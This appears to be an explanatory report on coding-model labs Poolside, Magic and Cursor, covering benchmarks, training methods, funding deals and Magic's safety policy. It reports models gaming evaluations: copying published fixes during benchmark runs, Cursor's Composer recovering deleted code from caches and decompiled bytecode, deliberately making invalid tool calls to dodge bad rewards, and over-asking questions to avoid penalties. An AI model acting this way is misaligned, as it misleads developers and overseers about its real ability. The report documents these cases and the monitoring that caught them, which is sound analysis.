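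Poolside ran its own models in its own harness, with generous computing resources on some tests. For each rival, it used the highest score it could find, which favors the rivals. It listed Fable 5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, for instance, while the benchmark team reported 83.8%. Poolside also published the full record of every attempt behind S 2.1's scores, so outsiders can check them.

S 2.1's results give some support to the bet on reinforcement learning, but they don't isolate its effect. Poolside pre-trained the model on the same data as its smaller predecessor, XS 2.1, which scored 33.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on DeepSWE. Poolside attributes most of the difference in scores to post-training, in which S 2.1 had more time and more steps for each attempt. But S 2.1 is also three and a half times as large. Much of its performance depends on reasoning at length before it acts. With reasoning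 switched off, its DeepSWE score falls from 40.4% to 16.5%, and it writes 99,000 tokens per attempt instead of 249,000. This is consistent with reinforcement learning having taught the model to reason usefully, though it may also have learned this from the worked examples it imitated, which contained reasoning too.

One of Poolside's demonstrations shows how running code can help outside software engineering. The team gave S 2.1 a question that Paul Erdős and three colleagues had asked in 1975. Let *B*ₖ be the number of ways to choose *k* items from 2*k*. Can a product of such numbers equal another product of them, with all the indices different, in infinitely many ways? The model had no internet access. It found the programming language Perl in its container, factored many of these numbers, looked for patterns, and after 68 minutes gave an infinite family of solutions. Its first member is

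*B*₁₁ × *B*₁₄ × *B*₁₈ × *B*₂₂ = *B*₁₂ × *B*₁₃ × *B*₁₇ × *B*₂₃

The family is easy to verify, since *B*ₖ₊₁ is 2(2*k* + 1)/(*k* + 1) times *B*ₖ and the factors cancel. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had already settled the question in January 2026. S 2.1 probably did not copy that solution, because its training data stopped in November 2025 and its own solution has a different form.

### Cheating on the benchmarks

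An agent could look up reference solutions for all four benchmarks used in the Laguna report, and the hidden tests can't detect whether a solution was copied.

Poolside removed the leftover history from its copies of the tasks and sent corrections to the benchmarks' maintainers. It then had a language model check every M.1 and XS.2 attempt for signs of copying, reviewed the results by hand, and found no significant cheating. Between the April announcement and the May report, scores rose on three of the benchmarks, which Poolside attributes to a longer context window. On the fourth, SWE-bench Multilingual, M.1 fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and XS.2 fell by a similar amount. In the meantime, the team had removed version tags that could lead an agent to later code, which may explain the drop.

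The problem returned with S 2.1. Early in post-training, fewer than 2% of its attempts showed signs of copying, but the share later rose above 50% on the SWE-bench family of tests. The model had learned to research problems online, and it often found the original repository and applied the published fix. Poolside rightly points out that a programmer would want an agent to use an existing solution, but a score earned that way is weak evidence that the model can solve a new problem. The team added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to use solutions it found online, and the share dropped below 2% again. The instruction worked less well on two other benchmarks, ProgramBench and MirrorCode.

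Reinforcement learning may well have encouraged this habit. If the model can access the network during training, an attempt that copies the fix earns the same reward of 1 as one that works out the fix, usually with less effort. For S 2.1, Poolside blocked access to parts of the network during training to make such shortcuts harder.

Other developers' models do the same. Naman Jain, of Cursor, had an agent audit attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and found that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When the project history was sealed and internet access restricted, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. These drops are larger than most of the gaps between M.1 and its open rivals. Since Poolside closed some of the loopholes and took its rivals' scores from elsewhere, the published comparisons may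 understate Laguna's standing. OpenAI also found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the comparisons less certain. Even on DeepSWE, Claude Opus read the answers from the project history, and Datacurve later had to withdraw some of its own scores after a similar mistake.

### The lost cluster and the turn to open weights

Poolside's models improved, but its plan to compete at the frontier failed. The company had raised at least $626 million by late 2025, according to YesPress, about six times what Smith thought a reliable coding tool would cost. In October 2025 Nvidia committed up to $1 billion more. That month Poolside also announced Project Horizon, a planned 2-gigawatt data center campus in West Texas. Two gigawatts is about the output of two large nuclear reactors. The cloud company CoreWeave was to supply more than 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs from December and lease the first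 part of the site for 15 years, according to Sacra.

In a letter to investors, described in TNW's *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (2026), Poolside wrote that it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion, or $50,000 per GPU, for a cluster of 40,000 GB300s due to start work in January. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. By comparison, Poolside had trained M.1 on 6,144 chips of an older generation.

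In the letter, Poolside claimed that 10,000 to 20,000 of the new GPUs would have been enough to build a model that rivaled the frontier. It expected the next year's frontier to require "far more than an order of magnitude larger cluster", and added that data center space and available chips were as much of a limit as money. The explanation is plausible, even though a company explaining a failure to its investors has reason to blame a missed deadline. S 2.1 outperformed much larger models, so Poolside could make good use of its computing, but it had far less than its strongest competitors.

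Three months after losing the cluster, Poolside began publishing its models' weights, starting with XS.2 in April 2026, followed by M.1 and then S 2.1. The company explains in *Laguna XS.2 and M.1* that the West needs strong open models and that outside users would help it improve faster. The paper does not mention the cluster. But a lab without a frontier model has less to lose by publishing its weights, and an open model can attract users who would not choose a second-best closed one.

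Open weights bring in little money directly. Anyone can run S 2.1 without paying Poolside, and the paid service that launched with it charged $0.20 per million output tokens. At that price, the output of an average DeepSWE attempt costs about five cents.

### Nvidia's licence and what remains

On August 21, 2026, news broke that Nvidia would pay $6 billion for a licence to the Model Factory. The licence is non-exclusive, so Poolside can keep using the software and license it to others. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees, but the founders are staying at Poolside. Nvidia agreed to invest $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money. Poolside plans to pass the $6 billion on to its investors by the end of 2027.

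Poolside said in the letter that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", the industry's word for buying a company to get its staff. But Nvidia made offers to 109 people, almost as many as worked on Poolside's models. In July, Kant had put that number at fewer than 115 engineers and researchers, of whom fewer than 70 built the model. If most of the 109 accept, Poolside will still have its software but few of the people who know how to use it.

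The new staff are to work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of open models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026). This may be the best clue to Nvidia's motives. S 2.1 had beaten Nemotron 3 Ultra by 14 points on Terminal-Bench with about a fifth of the parameters, and good open models create demand for Nvidia's chips. The Nemotron work does not explain the price, which comes to $55 million for each person who received an offer, and Nvidia has not explained it either.

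The deal's structure may have been valuable in itself, because a licence combined with job offers can avoid the government review that a purchase might bring. Nvidia had already made similar deals with two hardware startups, Groq for $20 billion and Enfabrica for about $900 million. Members of the US Congress criticized the Groq deal because it could avoid such a review.

Poolside's investors did well, and they keep their shares. If the $626 million covers most of what they invested, the payout is close to ten times their money. So a specialist lab can fail to reach the frontier and still be a very good investment, at least when a buyer wants its people and methods. The outcome is much less encouraging about whether a coding specialist can stay independent and compete with general labs.

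As of late August 2026, the founders were "not ready to share the updated vision". It was unclear whether Poolside would finish a larger Laguna model it had started training in mid-July. The Texas project continued under Poolside Infrastructure Company, which Poolside had spun out in January and which was building a 1.2-gigawatt data center.

The letter gives some idea of the new direction. Poolside now expects open models to make human-level ability cheap everywhere and software to become "a low margin commodity". It divides valuable problems into those limited by intelligence, such as software and accounting, and those limited by experiments, such as curing cancer. The company expects most future value to lie in the second group, because even a very capable model has to wait for results from the physical world. Poolside originally chose code because a computer can check it in seconds, and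 it now thinks this will make code less profitable.

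## Magic: very long context and a safety policy

Magic is also based in San Francisco and trains its own coding models, but it concentrated on how much code a model can take in at once. Eric Steinberger, who had worked part-time at Facebook's AI research laboratory while at university, co-founded the company in 2022 to automate software engineering as a route to AGI. In *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, one of Magic's investors, he argues that companies relying on other firms' models are at a serious disadvantage and that the most valuable applications will come from whoever controls the models.

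### A whole codebase in the window

Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) distinguishes between learning about a program during training, which leaves a model with what Magic calls "fuzzy memorization", and reading the code in the context window when someone asks a question. Training does not help with a company's private code that the model never saw. The usual remedy was retrieval, in which a separate program picks out passages that look relevant and passes only those to the model. If retrieval misses a file that depends on `median`, the model may fix the function and break the file. This is close to the "non-local context" problem that Smith blamed for Kite's failure.

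Magic proposed putting all of a program's code, its documentation and the libraries it uses in the context window, instead of selecting parts of them. The model would still need to know how to program, but it would not need to have memorized that particular program.

The first version, LTM-1 (for "long-term memory"), had a window of 5 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 lines of code. LLM Reference's *LTM* dates it to June 2023. According to SourceForge's *LTM-1*, Magic intended it for a coding assistant that could read a customer's entire repository, and hoped a long window would also let a model consult a record of its own earlier actions. LTM-2-mini followed in August 2024 with a window of 100 million tokens, which Magic says is about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels.

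Magic also trained a small prototype to edit code with the same long-context method. It reported that the prototype built a calculator using a custom interface framework it had seen only in its context window, and added a password strength meter to Documenso, an open-source program. Magic acknowledged that the prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, that its code was not yet good enough, and that the instructions for the password meter were more specific than a real request would be.

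### The cost of ordinary attention

To produce a new token, a standard language model compares it with every earlier token in the context, a step called attention. Each layer stores lists of numbers for every token, called keys, which it uses for the comparison, and values, which hold the information to pass on. The model keeps them in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them for each new token. This store, the KV cache, grows in proportion to the length of the context.

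Magic used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, for its comparison. Llama has 126 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token. Each of these is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache therefore needs

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 2 (keys and values) = 516,096 bytes per token

One of Nvidia's H100 GPUs has 80 gigabytes of memory, which gives these totals for a single user:

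| Context | KV cache | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 66 gigabytes | 0.8 |
| 1 million tokens | 516 gigabytes | 6.5 |
| 100 million tokens | 51.6 terabytes | 645 |

Magic rounded the size of the last cache down to 51 terabytes and calculated that holding it would take 638 GPUs. Llama's parameters, at 2 bytes each, would fill only about ten GPUs.

Computation also grows with context length. By Magic's formula, attention over 100 million tokens would take Llama about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations for each new token, about 500 times as many as the rest of the model. Reading the code before generating anything would take far more, because the model compares each token with all those before it, so the total rises with the square of the length. One prompt of 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/200 of the earlier estimate for all of Laguna M.1's pre-training.

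Magic reported that, at a context length of 100 million tokens, LTM-2-mini's method needed about one-thousandth of the compute per new token that Llama's attention would, and a small fraction of one H100's memory. An H100's entire memory could hold only 800 bytes per token at that length, so the method must store far less about each token than Llama does.

The comparison somewhat favors Magic. Meta designed Llama 3.1 for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and a smaller model with ordinary attention would have a smaller cache too. Magic expected its largest LTM-2 model to need twice as much compute as the mini version, which would still be one five-hundredth of what Llama needs. But the figures cover only attention and Magic's replacement for it.

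Outsiders cannot check the claim because Magic has not explained the method. In its announcement, Magic calls it a "sequence-dimension algorithm" and does not give LTM-2-mini's parameter count, a description of its training data or a score on a standard coding benchmark.

### HashHop

Magic published a test of long context. The usual one, Needle in a Haystack, hides a fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Magic objected that the fact tends to look out of place. A sentence about two people having coffee stands out in a novel about whales, so a model can discard nearly everything else and still pass. Even networks with a small, fixed amount of memory can do well on such tests.

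HashHop replaces the text with pairs of random strings, called hashes, in shuffled order. A tiny version might look like this:

```
qTzB → mLwK
hPvN → xDcR
mLwK → rGyS
xDcR → tFjA
rGyS → cVnH
```

The model must then give the chain that starts at qTzB. The first line leads to mLwK, the third leads from there to rGyS, and the fifth ends at cVnH, after three hops. The other two lines form a separate chain, irrelevant to the question. But the model gets the question only after reading the lines, and until then no line looks more important than another. Random strings also can't be compressed, so the model has to store all of them. Programs contain similar chains, for example when a report page calls a function that gets `median` from a third file.

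A model can write out each step or, in a harder version of the test, give only the last hash. When it wrote out the steps, Magic's model was always right at up to 32 million tokens, 95% of the time at 50 million, and 85% to 95% of the time at 100 million, for chains of one to six hops. When it had to make two hops at once, it scored 80% at 100 million tokens, and Magic reported worse results for three or more. These are strong results for memory, though Magic had trained the model on hashes beforehand.

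HashHop is much weaker evidence about coding. Hugging Face's *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* (2026), a community article, describes a program that solves it in about 300 lines of Python. The program treats each hash as a single token and gives it a random list of 128 numbers. Two lists are almost never alike, so comparing the question with every stored hash reliably finds the right one. The program scored 100% at every length up to 10 million tokens, though it cannot write code. A reader pointed out that an ordinary text search would probably work too.

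The trick works because the question in HashHop always contains an exact copy of the string to look up. A bug report may say that the typical salary looks too high without mentioning `median`, so the model has to make the connection. HashHop doesn't measure this ability, or whether a model can weigh several passages together, notice that one is out of date, and write a change that passes the tests.

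The article's author then built a search model that finds functions by name or by description. It made no errors when searching 2,000 functions, but with 20,000 its accuracy fell to 70% for exact names and 67% for descriptions. The system, using a small open model to write the code, also produced a calculator and a password meter like Magic's. This is only a loose replication because the framework and application were different, but it suggests that the two demonstrations do not require a window of 100 million tokens.

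### Agents that search instead

Most coding agents now rely on search and have context windows of up to about a million tokens. An agent asked to fix the salary report might search the project for "salary", open the file that produces the report, see that it calls `median`, and then search for that name. It reads perhaps five files out of thousands, edits one and runs the tests. If the session grows too long for the window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The agent can reopen files from disk if the summary leaves something out.

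This differs from the retrieval that Magic criticized, because the model chooses each search based on the last result and can try again if that result is poor. It also works with ordinary attention. If the five files have 300 lines each, they come to about 15,000 tokens and would take up less than 8 gigabytes of Llama's cache. A million tokens is already enough for a project of about 100,000 lines, so many customers could load their whole program without anything like LTM-2-mini.

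A model with a large advertised context window may not be able to use everything in it. Hugging Face's article gives HashHop scores for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash of 96% at 10,000 tokens, 77% at 100,000 and 4% at 1 million. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, and newer models may do far better.

The best evidence for search is that the leading agents rely on it and now finish most of DeepSWE's multi-file tasks. Their success also reflects the models' general skill, and Magic has published no score on comparable tasks, so it is unclear how an LTM model would have done. Search probably works worst when a change affects code that shares no obvious words with it. Summaries can also lose a detail that later matters. A model with the whole program in its context window would have an advantage in both cases if it could reason over that much text, and it could still use search and tests.

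Another of Steinberger's predictions was more accurate. In the interview, he called reliability over long tasks the main unsolved problem and predicted that models would need to use far more computing on the hardest steps, possibly a million times as much on a single token. Magic's stated goal was a reliable new feature for $100 and ten minutes of work. Later coding models, including Laguna S 2.1, improved a great deal by reasoning at length before acting.

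### Funding, staff and releases

By August 2024, Magic had raised $515 million. The latest $320 million came from former Google head Eric Schmidt, Jane Street, Sequoia, Atlassian and others. According to Hugging Face's article, the company was worth $1.5 billion. Magic had 23 employees and about 8,000 H100s, more GPUs than Poolside later used to train Laguna M.1. It was training a larger LTM-2 model and planning two new computing clusters with Google Cloud. The second cluster could grow to tens of thousands of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

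As of January 2026, the article's author had found no product launch, public access to a model or research paper from Magic since the announcement. LLM Reference's *Magic*, a directory page last checked on December 1, 2026, still has LTM-2-mini as the company's latest model. A directory would not list private work for customers, so this does not show that Magic has stopped training models. It is not publicly known whether Magic finished LTM-2, how many people it employs now, how much money it has left or why it has made so little public since the announcement.

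### The AGI Readiness Policy

Magic is also one of twelve companies that have published a policy for handling severe risks from their models. The others include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all much larger. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reproduces long passages of Magic's policy.

Magic's safety policy sets a threshold on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The benchmark's maintainers keep adding problems so that models are less likely to have seen the answers. If a Magic model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests are not ready by then, Magic promises to "halt further model development" until they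 are. The company also tracks private benchmarks.

Magic plans to test for four dangers. It calls the levels below illustrative and promises to work out detailed tests with experts before it releases a frontier coding model.

| Danger | Level that would call for strong safeguards |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure; or gives a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking it |
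| AI research | Dramatically speeds up AI progress, or can replace senior machine-learning researchers |
| Autonomous replication | Given its own parameters and told to do so, can pay for its own operation through cybercrime and make many copies of itself |
| Biological weapons | Enables a non-expert to make a pandemic agent, or an expert to make a new biological threat |

If a model proves proficient in any of these areas, Magic promises to make the model's parameters very hard to steal and to restrict which employees can access them. Before wide release, the model would also need safeguards against misuse, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring its output. Magic left the full list of safeguards for later. If a danger passes a "red line", the company may delay or pause development until it has contained the problem.

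The engineering team runs the coding benchmarks, possibly with outside advisers, and must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes a threshold. A designated employee reports to the board every quarter. Only the board can approve a higher threshold, with advice from outside experts in security and AI safety.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Magic came tenth with 11%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest score, 34%. Magic tied for first on stating its thresholds in numbers, though with only 25%, and scored zero on sharing test results and on naming people responsible for particular risks. The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully Magic works in practice. A company of 23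 people with no model on the market may also have had little reason to write more.

The 50% trigger made most sense as a way for a small lab to postpone expensive tests until its models were good enough to need them. Passing it no longer shows that a model is unusually capable. Claude Fable 5 solves about 80% of SWE-Bench Pro, and any competitive coding model in late 2026 would almost certainly pass 50% on contest problems. But as a condition for release, the rule is stricter than it was in 2024, because it would now apply to practically any model worth selling.

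Magic could respond by raising the threshold, which the policy allows if public evidence shows that models above it can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. The wide availability of strong open models shows only that people can obtain them, not that their spread is safe. The policy also requires dangerous-capability tests before Magic releases a model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance". This rule has become easier to avoid because the frontier has advanced so far. A model slightly behind the leaders would be exempt from it even if the model could do serious harm. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards can weaken across the industry when companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

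A more basic weakness is that LiveCodeBench problems are short. A model that could hold 10 million lines of code in its window might be unusually good at finding security flaws that depend on several distant files, and a contest score would not measure that ability. Magic's private benchmarks may test for it, but the company has not published them. It would be better to start the dangerous-capability tests whenever a new model can handle much more code than the last one, whatever its contest score. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published policies, includes the latest updates to Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, but no update to Magic's.

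## Cursor and Cognition: coding products that train models

Cursor sells a code editor, and Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin. Both companies began training models to improve these products, which programmers were already using.

### Why a reseller would train its own model

A company that resells a general lab's model usually pays for every token, while its customers often pay a flat monthly fee. The Batch cites tests by Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost an average of $4.14 per coding task at its highest reasoning setting. Cursor's cheapest paid plan, at $20 a month, would cover fewer than five such tasks at list prices. Composer 2.5, which Cursor released in May 2026, cost $0.44 per task, so the same $20 would cover about 45. Cursor may pay less than list price, and few customers need the highest setting for every task, but a flat fee is much easier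 to offer with the cheaper model.

Composer 2.5 was also faster, averaging 6.7 minutes per task. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's tool Claude Code, averaged 8.8 minutes at medium effort and 17.7 at maximum.

A reseller can change the prompt and the tools around a rented model, but it can't retrain the model to drop a habit that annoys users. It also depends on its suppliers' goodwill. Cursor's suppliers sold competing coding tools, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models.

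### From the first Composer to Composer 2

Cursor tested an early prototype under the name Cheetah. Users liked its speed but did not find it good enough for daily work, according to notes by the conference organizer AI Engineer on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. The team then built a benchmark from its own code and aimed for a model that Cursor's developers would choose every day. Learning to make several tool calls at once and to use semantic search, which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording, helped the model reach that goal.

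Cursor released the first Composer on October 29, 2025. Willison could not find a way to call it from outside Cursor's editor. Cursor (2025) published scores only on its internal benchmark and grouped rival models into classes such as "Best Open", so outsiders had little basis for judging the model.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor increased reinforcement learning more than twentyfold. Composer 2 followed in March 2026 and added continued pre-training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the scores below, in percent.

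| Model | CursorBench 3 (Cursor's own) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

Cursor ran nearly all of these tests in its own harness. The exception is Opus on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor used the public leaderboard score for Opus running in Claude Code. The scores rivals report for their own models are mostly higher. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported 65.4% for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4. Composer 2 scored above the leaderboard result for Opus but below Anthropic's figure.

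Cursor trained Composer 1.5 with twenty times as much reinforcement learning, which raised its scores by six to nine points, a real but small gain for such an increase. Composer 2 improved by more on two of the three tests, but the causes are hard to separate because Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5 and added both continued pre-training and more reinforcement learning.

An experiment on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, gives some evidence that continued pre-training helps. Cursor's researchers gave three copies of the model small, medium and large amounts of extra training on code, then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code then earned higher rewards. At full scale, Cursor gave Kimi extra training on code, first on passages of up to 32,000 tokens and then on passages of up to 256,000.

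Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 25 points on CursorBench but by less than 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, or less than 1 using Moonshot's own score for Kimi. Cursor would expect this pattern, since it trained the model for its users' work and considers public benchmarks a poor guide to it. But Cursor also chose CursorBench's tasks and harness. The 14-point gain on Terminal-Bench is better evidence that the training helped beyond Cursor's own tests.

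### Training inside the product

Cursor's main idea is to make training resemble real use as closely as possible. Each attempt at a task runs in a separate virtual machine with a full development environment, including a web browser. The model has the same tools as in a customer's editor, so it can read and edit files, run commands, and search the project or the web. Some tools, such as semantic search, rely on Cursor's servers, so the company runs a second copy of its production system just for training.

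Fireworks AI, the hosting company through which Cursor licensed Kimi, runs the model as it makes its attempts. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so Cursor updates Fireworks' copy after every step by sending just the compressed differences. These come to a few gigabytes, while a full copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up at least 500 gigabytes.

Small differences between training and real use can matter. Federico Cassano, a Cursor researcher, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is artificial, and then tries tricks that might earn a better reward. The model may learn habits that are useless or harmful in a real project. Cursor keeps a few differences on purpose. For example, it checks the model's tool calls more strictly during training to encourage precision.

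Composer also learns to write its own summaries of long sessions. In training, a single attempt can include several summaries, and the final reward applies to their tokens as well as to the code. A summary of the agent's earlier search becomes more likely if the agent then fixes `median`, and less likely if it omits which file calls `median` and the agent fails. Cursor found that this method led to fewer errors and used far fewer tokens than a separate prompt for a summary.

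During training, Cursor rewards the model for coding style and clear communication as well as correct code, and penalizes habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Its researchers also watch for new habits. Once, the model began writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, and another time it stopped using any tool except the command line.

A further penalty discourages wasted effort:

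*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

Here *x* is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. If, for example, *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty. After 99 units, three more add only 0.3. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to finish a simple request quickly, but gives it little incentive to abandon a hard one that has already taken a hundred steps.

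Such small rewards can distort training when every attempt passes the tests. Many labs divide each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. If four correct attempts differ only slightly in style, the spread is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large parameter update. Cursor therefore doesn't divide by the spread.

### Feedback on a single step

A single reward at the end of a session gives little information about which step was a mistake, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls and one bad call hardly affects the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method called targeted textual feedback, which corrects the model at the step where it went wrong.

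Suppose the agent calls a tool named `find_function`, which does not exist, gets a "Tool not found" error, and goes on to fix the bug. The attempt earns its full reward, so the bad call becomes slightly more likely along with everything else. Cursor's training program goes back to that step and inserts a hint into the context, such as a reminder of the available tools. It then compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint:

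| Next tool call | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| `find_function` (does not exist) | 70% | 2% |
| `search` | 30% | 98% |

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Cursor's procedure. The probabilities with the hint serve as the teacher, and those without it as the student. An extra term in the loss moves the student toward the teacher for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole attempt. The model should eventually choose `search` without the hint.

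Poolside handles the same mistake with a small penalty on the step that caused the error. The penalty only makes the wrong call less likely, while the hint also indicates a better one. Cursor also used hints to improve coding style and explanations, which test suites can't score. The teacher is the same model with an extra sentence in its context, so it can reinforce what the model would do if reminded but probably can't teach a skill the model lacks. Cursor's announcement doesn't compare scores with and without the method, so the method's contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown.

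Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. As the model improved, it began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor needed harder ones. For some of these, an agent deletes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest functional. The model then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests check the result.

This produced some inventive reward hacking. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents.

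### Learning from users

A simulated environment can reproduce a customer's computer fairly well, but not the customer's behavior. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor uses real sessions as training data. The company first used this approach for Tab, its code-completion feature.

Each cycle begins with a version of Composer already in use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. For example, it rewards the model when a user keeps an edit and penalizes it when the user sends an annoyed follow-up message. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, and Cursor runs the new version on CursorBench and other tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because feedback on an old version is less useful for improving a model that has since changed.

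In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The cycle requires a popular product, but a company that can repeat it several times a day may be able to build on these modest gains.

User reactions are a weaker verifier than a good test. Someone whose lists all have an odd number of items would keep the faulty `median` function. The reward can also go wrong in ways hard to foresee. Cursor at first threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

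Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. It would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to detect, since they complain when the work isn't done. Users are likely to notice an agent that keeps asking questions, but less likely to notice a hidden bug or a security flaw. Feedback will also become rarer as agents take on longer jobs, though Cursor may learn more from a judgment on finished work than from a reaction to one edit.

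### Composer 2.5 against the general models

Composer 2.5 came close to the best general models of May 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several coding tests, Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's Codex, and Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's command-line tool. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored below Composer 2.5 in Cursor's tool. This supports Cursor's view that a model and its harness should be developed together, but it also shows that general labs gain from the same approach.

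Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on a version of SWE-bench Multilingual, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. It also ranked first on a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro, but that result needs some caution given how far Composer's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell in Jain's audit.

On CursorBench, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher at their highest settings (64.8% and 64.3%) and lower at their default settings (61.6% and 59.2%). Cursor reports that Composer cost less than a dollar per task, while its rivals cost up to eleven dollars.

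The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Cursor's default is a faster version with the same ability at six times the price. Artificial Analysis used the fast version when it measured a cost of $0.44 per task, so the saving over Opus at maximum effort does not depend on the cheaper rate. Composer's main advantage was therefore its cost. It offered most of the leading models' ability at about a tenth of the price of the most expensive option, though it did not set a new standard for difficult work.

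### The dispute over Kimi

Cursor announced Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. After outsiders identified the base model, the company admitted that the omission was a mistake and promised to name the base in future posts. It said its licence came through Fireworks, and Moonshot confirmed that the arrangement was authorized, so the dispute was only about credit. The technical report and the announcement of Composer 2.5 name Kimi K2.5.

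The newsletter author handyai objected in *Model Drop* that Cursor had credited Moonshot only under pressure, relied on its own benchmark, and released Composer 2.5 without a system card, the document in which many labs describe a model's risks and safety tests. The last complaint is probably the most serious, because extensive further training can change a model's behavior, and any safety testing Moonshot did on Kimi would not cover the retrained model.

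Cursor had taken a good open model and made it much better at one job, using far more computing for Composer 2.5 than Moonshot had used for the base. The omission also made it look as if Cursor had built a trillion-parameter model from scratch.

### From computing partner to owner

In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the general lab SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Cursor said it had wanted to train larger models but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The agreement let it use SpaceX's Colossus computing clusters. In return, SpaceX got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

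Cursor had run into the same obstacle as Poolside, but it gave up its independence to get computing power from a general lab. SpaceX announced in June that it would buy the company entirely with stock, and Cursor (2026) confirmed on August 14 that the purchase was complete.

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on July 8. It was trained on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs (樊, 2026, *SpaceX联手Cursor发布Grok 4.5*), roughly the scale of the cluster that Poolside had lost. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an internal memo compared the model with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that the companies had delayed the launch by a few days to make it more efficient. Musk called it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" in a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

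*SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Cursor described Grok 4.5 as the first model it had built for more than software engineering. Its intended uses included legal and financial work, whereas the Composer line had specialized entirely in code.

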